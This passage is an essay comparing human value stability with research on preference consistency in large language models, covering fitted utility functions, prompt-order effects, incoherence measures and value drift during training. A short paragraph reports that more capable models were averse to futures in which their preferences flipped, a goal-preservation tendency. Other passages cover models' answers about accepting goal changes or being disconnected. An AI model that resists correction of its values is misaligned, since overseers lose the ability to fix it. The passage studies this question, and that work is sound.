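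The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered, since both cover the decade from 30 to 40. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but persisted past 50. Older people also remembered and predicted less change than younger people, which again suggests that revisions get smaller with age.

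Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, objected that the study relied on memory instead of measuring change as it happened, and that people may exaggerate how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had checked this for personality, using 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about nine years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 means no change. In the French sample, agreement was 0.51 between people's current and remembered answers, and 0.65 between their current and predicted answers. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but predict too little future change.

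But two tests taken years apart would differ somewhat even if nobody changed, because people answer imperfectly. Someone predicting her future answers can copy the ones she just gave, errors included. Part of the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 may therefore be measurement error, the problem that led Kiley and Vaisey to require three interviews. There was also no comparable check for values.

Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. In another part of the research, people said whether their favourite food, music, hobby, kind of holiday and best friend would be the same in ten years. Suppose each has a 30% chance of changing. The best prediction for each is "the same", yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A person could therefore be right to expect some change without being able to predict which favourite will change. Similarly,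 someone who is equally likely to become more or less concerned about security should predict that her rating will stay the same.

Quoidbach and colleagues also asked another 1,163 people simply how much they would change "as a person", and they too predicted less change than older people reported. Ellenberg's objection therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between predicted and reported change, but it does mean that the size of the gap measured for values is unreliable.

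If the gap is real, it matters most for planning. Fernando could commit his pension to charity only because he foresaw that his tastes would change. An adult who doesn't foresee such changes is a naive planner, even if her preferences today are coherent. In a smaller experiment with 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another would pay $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week.

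### Children, moves and other events

Having a child is a standard example of a transformative experience, so one would expect parents' values to change. Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change in people's views on the ideal number of children and on whether children should obey or think for themselves. They suggest that becoming a parent could cause this change, but didn't test it. In a dissertation on Germans' life goals, such as having children or a successful career, Buchinger found periods of stability and periods of change that matched the tasks of each stage of life. Expected utility theory with constant utilities might therefore apply to someone for, for example, fifteen years, not apply for the next three, and then apply again.

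Such patterns don't show that events cause the changes. People who want children more are more likely to have them, and may have started wanting them years earlier. There is more research on personality, but personality traits are not values. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2024) combined seven panels with 196,256 participants and found several consistent changes in personality after life events. According to PsyPost's *How people interpret life milestones is tied to how their personalities develop* (2026), Lara Oeltjen and Christian Kandler found these effects so volatile that differently designed studies are unlikely to agree.

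Migration is harder to study this way because national panels rarely record the same person's values both before and after a move. They generally stop interviewing people who move abroad, and they interview immigrants only after they arrive.

### Attitudes to risk

Attitudes to risk matter more directly to expected utility theory because they determine the shape of a person's utility function for money. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes that they are moderately stable but not constant. They change systematically over the life cycle and after shocks such as economic crises and natural disasters, and they vary temporarily with stress and emotion.

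Psychologists often call a trait stable if people keep their order relative to one another. Suppose that at thirty, Ann would swap an even chance of £100 or nothing for as little as £45, and Ben would swap it for £35. At sixty, Ann would accept £35 and Ben £25. Ben is still the more cautious, so the trait is stable in this sense. But if £0 has a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1, the sum with a utility of 0.5 for Ann has fallen from £45 to £35. This counts against assuming that utilities stay constant in adulthood, but not against the axioms of expected utility theory.

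How stable people look also depends on the measure. Researchers at the University of Basel found that people's descriptions of how much risk they take were considerably more stable over periods of up to ten years than their choices among money lotteries. People may choose carelessly among lotteries, or they may keep the same picture of themselves while their behaviour changes. The lottery choices are closer to what von Neumann and Morgenstern used to define utility.

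### What fixed questions miss

A panel survey can track answers only to the questions its designers thought to ask. Kiley and Vaisey needed items that the survey had repeated three times, which favours subjects people had already been discussing for years. Edelmann and colleagues note that lasting change may be more common on new issues, such as vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. A retired engineer who discovers shared houses would have no earlier answer to compare with her new one, because nobody would have asked her about them. The surveys therefore probably underestimate the kind of change that Ammann's argument depends on.

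Some of the changes they do find aren't changes in values. Confidence in the leadership of the US executive branch had the highest φ of all 183 items. When Kiley and Vaisey analyzed the panels separately, only the one from 2008 to 2012 showed significant lasting change, and a new president took office between its first two interviews. Someone could have wanted the same things from a president throughout but judged the new one differently, which is ordinary learning.

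Answers can also stay the same when a person's values change. A woman may rate both independence and safety "very important" at forty and at eighty, even though she would have given up safety to live alone at forty but no longer would at eighty. Choices depend on such trade-offs, which separate ratings don't measure.

Interviews two years apart also can't show how long people take to settle a question, which matters as much as how often new questions arise. Suppose a man says that marriage is very important to him, spends most of the next year unable to decide whether to leave his wife, and stays. He gives the same answer at the next interview, so the survey records no change, although for most of that year he had no ranking of staying and leaving.

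## Tests of preference consistency in AI models

A researcher can ask an AI model thousands of questions in a day, and repeat each one twenty times without the model remembering its earlier answers. Panel researchers wait years between interviews and can ask each person only a limited number of questions. Both sides of the dispute also make predictions about AI systems. Bales expects that pressure to avoid exploitation will push capable systems towards maximizing expected utility, while Ammann expects even highly advanced systems to remain open to changes in their values.

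### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty, and then proceeded in four steps:

1. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer. It could answer only "A" or "B".
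2. They asked ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other. If a model picked the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for the kayak.
3. They repeated this for about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on pairs that looked hard to rank.
4. They looked for the utilities that best fitted the answers, and checked whether these predicted the model's choices between pairs they had left out.

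The fitted utilities have some noise built in. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0.5, a coffee mug has −0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, so the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time.

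Mazeika and colleagues compared several measures of each model's coherence with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that they used to measure capability. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they also compared some of these coherence measures with those of a program that answers at random.

| Property | Measure | Correlation with MMLU score | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
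| Completeness | Average strength of preference, from 50% to 100% | 0.87 | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Transitivity | Chance that three outcomes form a cycle (correlation uses its logarithm) | −0.79 | about 2.5% | about 33% |
| Fit of a utility function | Accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting | 0.76 | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Expected utility, stated probabilities | Average error | −0.87 | | |
| Expected utility, unstated probabilities | Average error | −0.68 | | |

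(Mazeika and colleagues write that the chance of a cycle falls below 1% for the largest models, although their own figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%.)

To measure how closely a model's preferences followed expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the list of outcomes and fitted utilities to them in the same way. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has a fitted utility of −0.6, an even chance of either has an expected utility of 0.2. If the lottery's fitted utility is 0.5, the error is 0.3. In some lotteries, such as those on the result of a coming election, the model had to estimate the probabilities itself.

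Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between lotteries, whereas the utilities here come from how reliably a model picks one certain outcome over another. The two scales could disagree, so comparing them is a real test, and they agreed better in more capable models. But a small average error doesn't rule out Allais's pair of choices, which depends on a systematic error in a few particular gambles.

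The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The most capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also found some support for the goal-preservation argument. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which its ranking had flipped, and measured how it ranked that future against other outcomes. More capable models tended to be more averse to futures in which a strong preference had flipped. The researchers add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

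If capability is a proxy for maturity, the weak thesis predicts these results. How strongly they support it depends on what the forced choices measure.

### Order, wording and missing preferences

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A", the first option listed, in both orders. It also chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, regardless of order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. They found that averaging over the two orders, which turns this pattern into a 50% preference for each option, made the utilities fit much better across many models.

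Averaging would probably improve the fit whatever caused the habit, though, because it removes an influence unrelated to the outcomes. One would also expect the habit from a preferential gap. Thornley's test of adding a dollar could distinguish such a gap from exact indifference. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should choose the money when offered $3,001. If it kept answering "A" for every sum between, say, $2,000 and $6,000, it would look more like the owner of the Fabergé egg. Raising the offer straight from $3,000 to $10,000 cannot distinguish these cases, and the fitting procedure treats both as a tie.

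In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let a model answer that it was indifferent, and reported that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. This is a serious problem, particularly for the measure of completeness, because a test without a "neither" option makes agents look more decisive than they are.

Khan and colleagues also gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its words. Neither change affects what the question means, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of people in different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

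Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks on their own method. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

These findings can be reconciled, because a correlation across a wide range of outcomes can stay high even if many close comparisons flip. The 500 outcomes include receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any change of wording will leave those two in the same order. Each survey question asked for a degree of agreement on a single issue, where a small shift is enough to change the answer. So these models probably ranked very different things consistently but were much less consistent with similar things, which people also have trouble ranking.

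### Preferences that do not motivate

A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked without the ranking affecting its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested for this in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices with religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, a slightly higher share than for GPT-4o in the earlier research.

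The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other language models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| What differed between the two pieces | How often the first kind won, leaving out ties |
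|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell the difference. So the utilities predicted what the models would say when choosing between outcomes, but not how well they would work for those outcomes. This illustrates Ammann's complaint about inferring preferences from choices and then treating them as causes of behaviour in general.

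One could answer that a conscientious translator also does equally good work for clients she likes and clients she doesn't. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the task, so a model with real preferences might have learned to set them aside while working. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and others (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but didn't reliably predict how well they performed. The utilities seem to describe some of what these models do, but a theory of the whole agent would have to describe more.

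### The claim that cleverer systems are less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He argued that acting only to maximize a utility function is an extremely strong constraint, which should be harder for more complex systems to satisfy.

Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and different people ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, points out that Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends, and doubts that it supports his conclusions. People also know far more about the conflicting aims of a large company than about those of an ant, so the company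 may just look less coherent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is defined as variance divided by error, which can be measured, for example, as the squared distance from the right answer.

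| The model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 10 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

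Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning in every setting. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this by itself, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. On science questions, they split a model's answers at its median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were much more incoherent but about as accurate. The same was true of software repairs in which the model took more actions.

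Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, so a rise in incoherence doesn't mean that their answers varied more. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, the model becomes more accurate and more consistent, but its incoherence (variance as a share of total error) rises from 40% to 67%.

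Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The models seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The objection is right, so the incoherence measure shows only what kind of mistakes a model makes, not how well expected utility theory fits the model overall.

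Most of these mistakes also have little to do with values. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time to a chemistry question is more like the woman who hadn't calculated a digit of π than like someone who doesn't know what she wants. The safety questions have more to do with values. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. This is only one example, but the model seems to have no settled attitude to being disconnected.

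### How both results can hold

Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's stated preferences agree with each other, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether its performance is the same each time it attempts a task. A model could be consistent in the first sense but not the second, just as a traveller who always says she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok may still book the wrong flight after an evening of comparing fares.

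The methods also differ in ways that favour these results. *Utility Engineering* combines 20 answers to each question and tests whether the fitted utilities predict the more frequent answer, which removes much of the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. For example, with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3, incoherence is 75%. Averaging six answers cuts the variance to 0.5 and the incoherence to 33%.

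Task length also matters. A model answers a forced choice with one letter, but it may need many actions to repair software, and each action affects the next. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from one, it will complete a single step correctly 99% of the time but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. The two lines of research roughly agree on short, easy questions, where more capable models were more consistent in both.

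For the weak thesis, this means that a system's preferences can become consistent in preference tests well before its behavior does. For the strong thesis, it means that inconsistent behavior on long tasks is poor evidence that a system's values are not fully formed, because an accumulation of small errors would produce it too.

### Following one model as it changes

Comparing models of different sizes does not show how a single agent develops. A seven-year-old can grow into an undergraduate, but developers train Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B separately, and a difference between them could come from their size, their data or their later training. To test the weak thesis directly, researchers would have to question the same model at several points in its training.

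*Value Drifts* (2025) measures how models' opinions on topics such as abortion change during training. After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then train it on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimization). In small Llama 3 models, preference optimization made very little difference to the opinions the models held after supervised fine-tuning. This was true of all three common methods tested, and the small changes that did occur came early.

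This looks like a short period of change followed by stability, but the result covers only some popular sets of training data. The models' values may have stayed stable because those data contained little that would change them. Other training can change a model's values a good deal. When Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 comparisons to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

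*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five ways of training a model after it has learned to continue text, and repeats each with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. It doesn't score the models before this training, so it can't show which preferences they already had.

There is even less evidence about change during use. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for its preferences at ten points in a long series of software tasks, and the utilities of seven outcomes hardly changed. But the model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, and the tasks had no obvious bearing on preferences such as wanting a kayak. None of these studies follows a model through months of use or tests a system that keeps learning as it works, as agents in continual reinforcement learning do. They therefore leave Ammann's prediction about advanced AI systems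 almost untested.

Forced choices would also be a poor way to test it. If researchers described an outcome that was absent from a model's training, the model would still have to answer "A" or "B", and the fitting procedure would assign the outcome a utility even if the model had no attitude to it. A better test would allow "no preference", repeat the same comparisons throughout one model's training, and introduce unfamiliar outcomes at each stage. The weak thesis predicts that "no preference" would become rare even for unfamiliar outcomes, while the strong thesis predicts that it would keep coming back.
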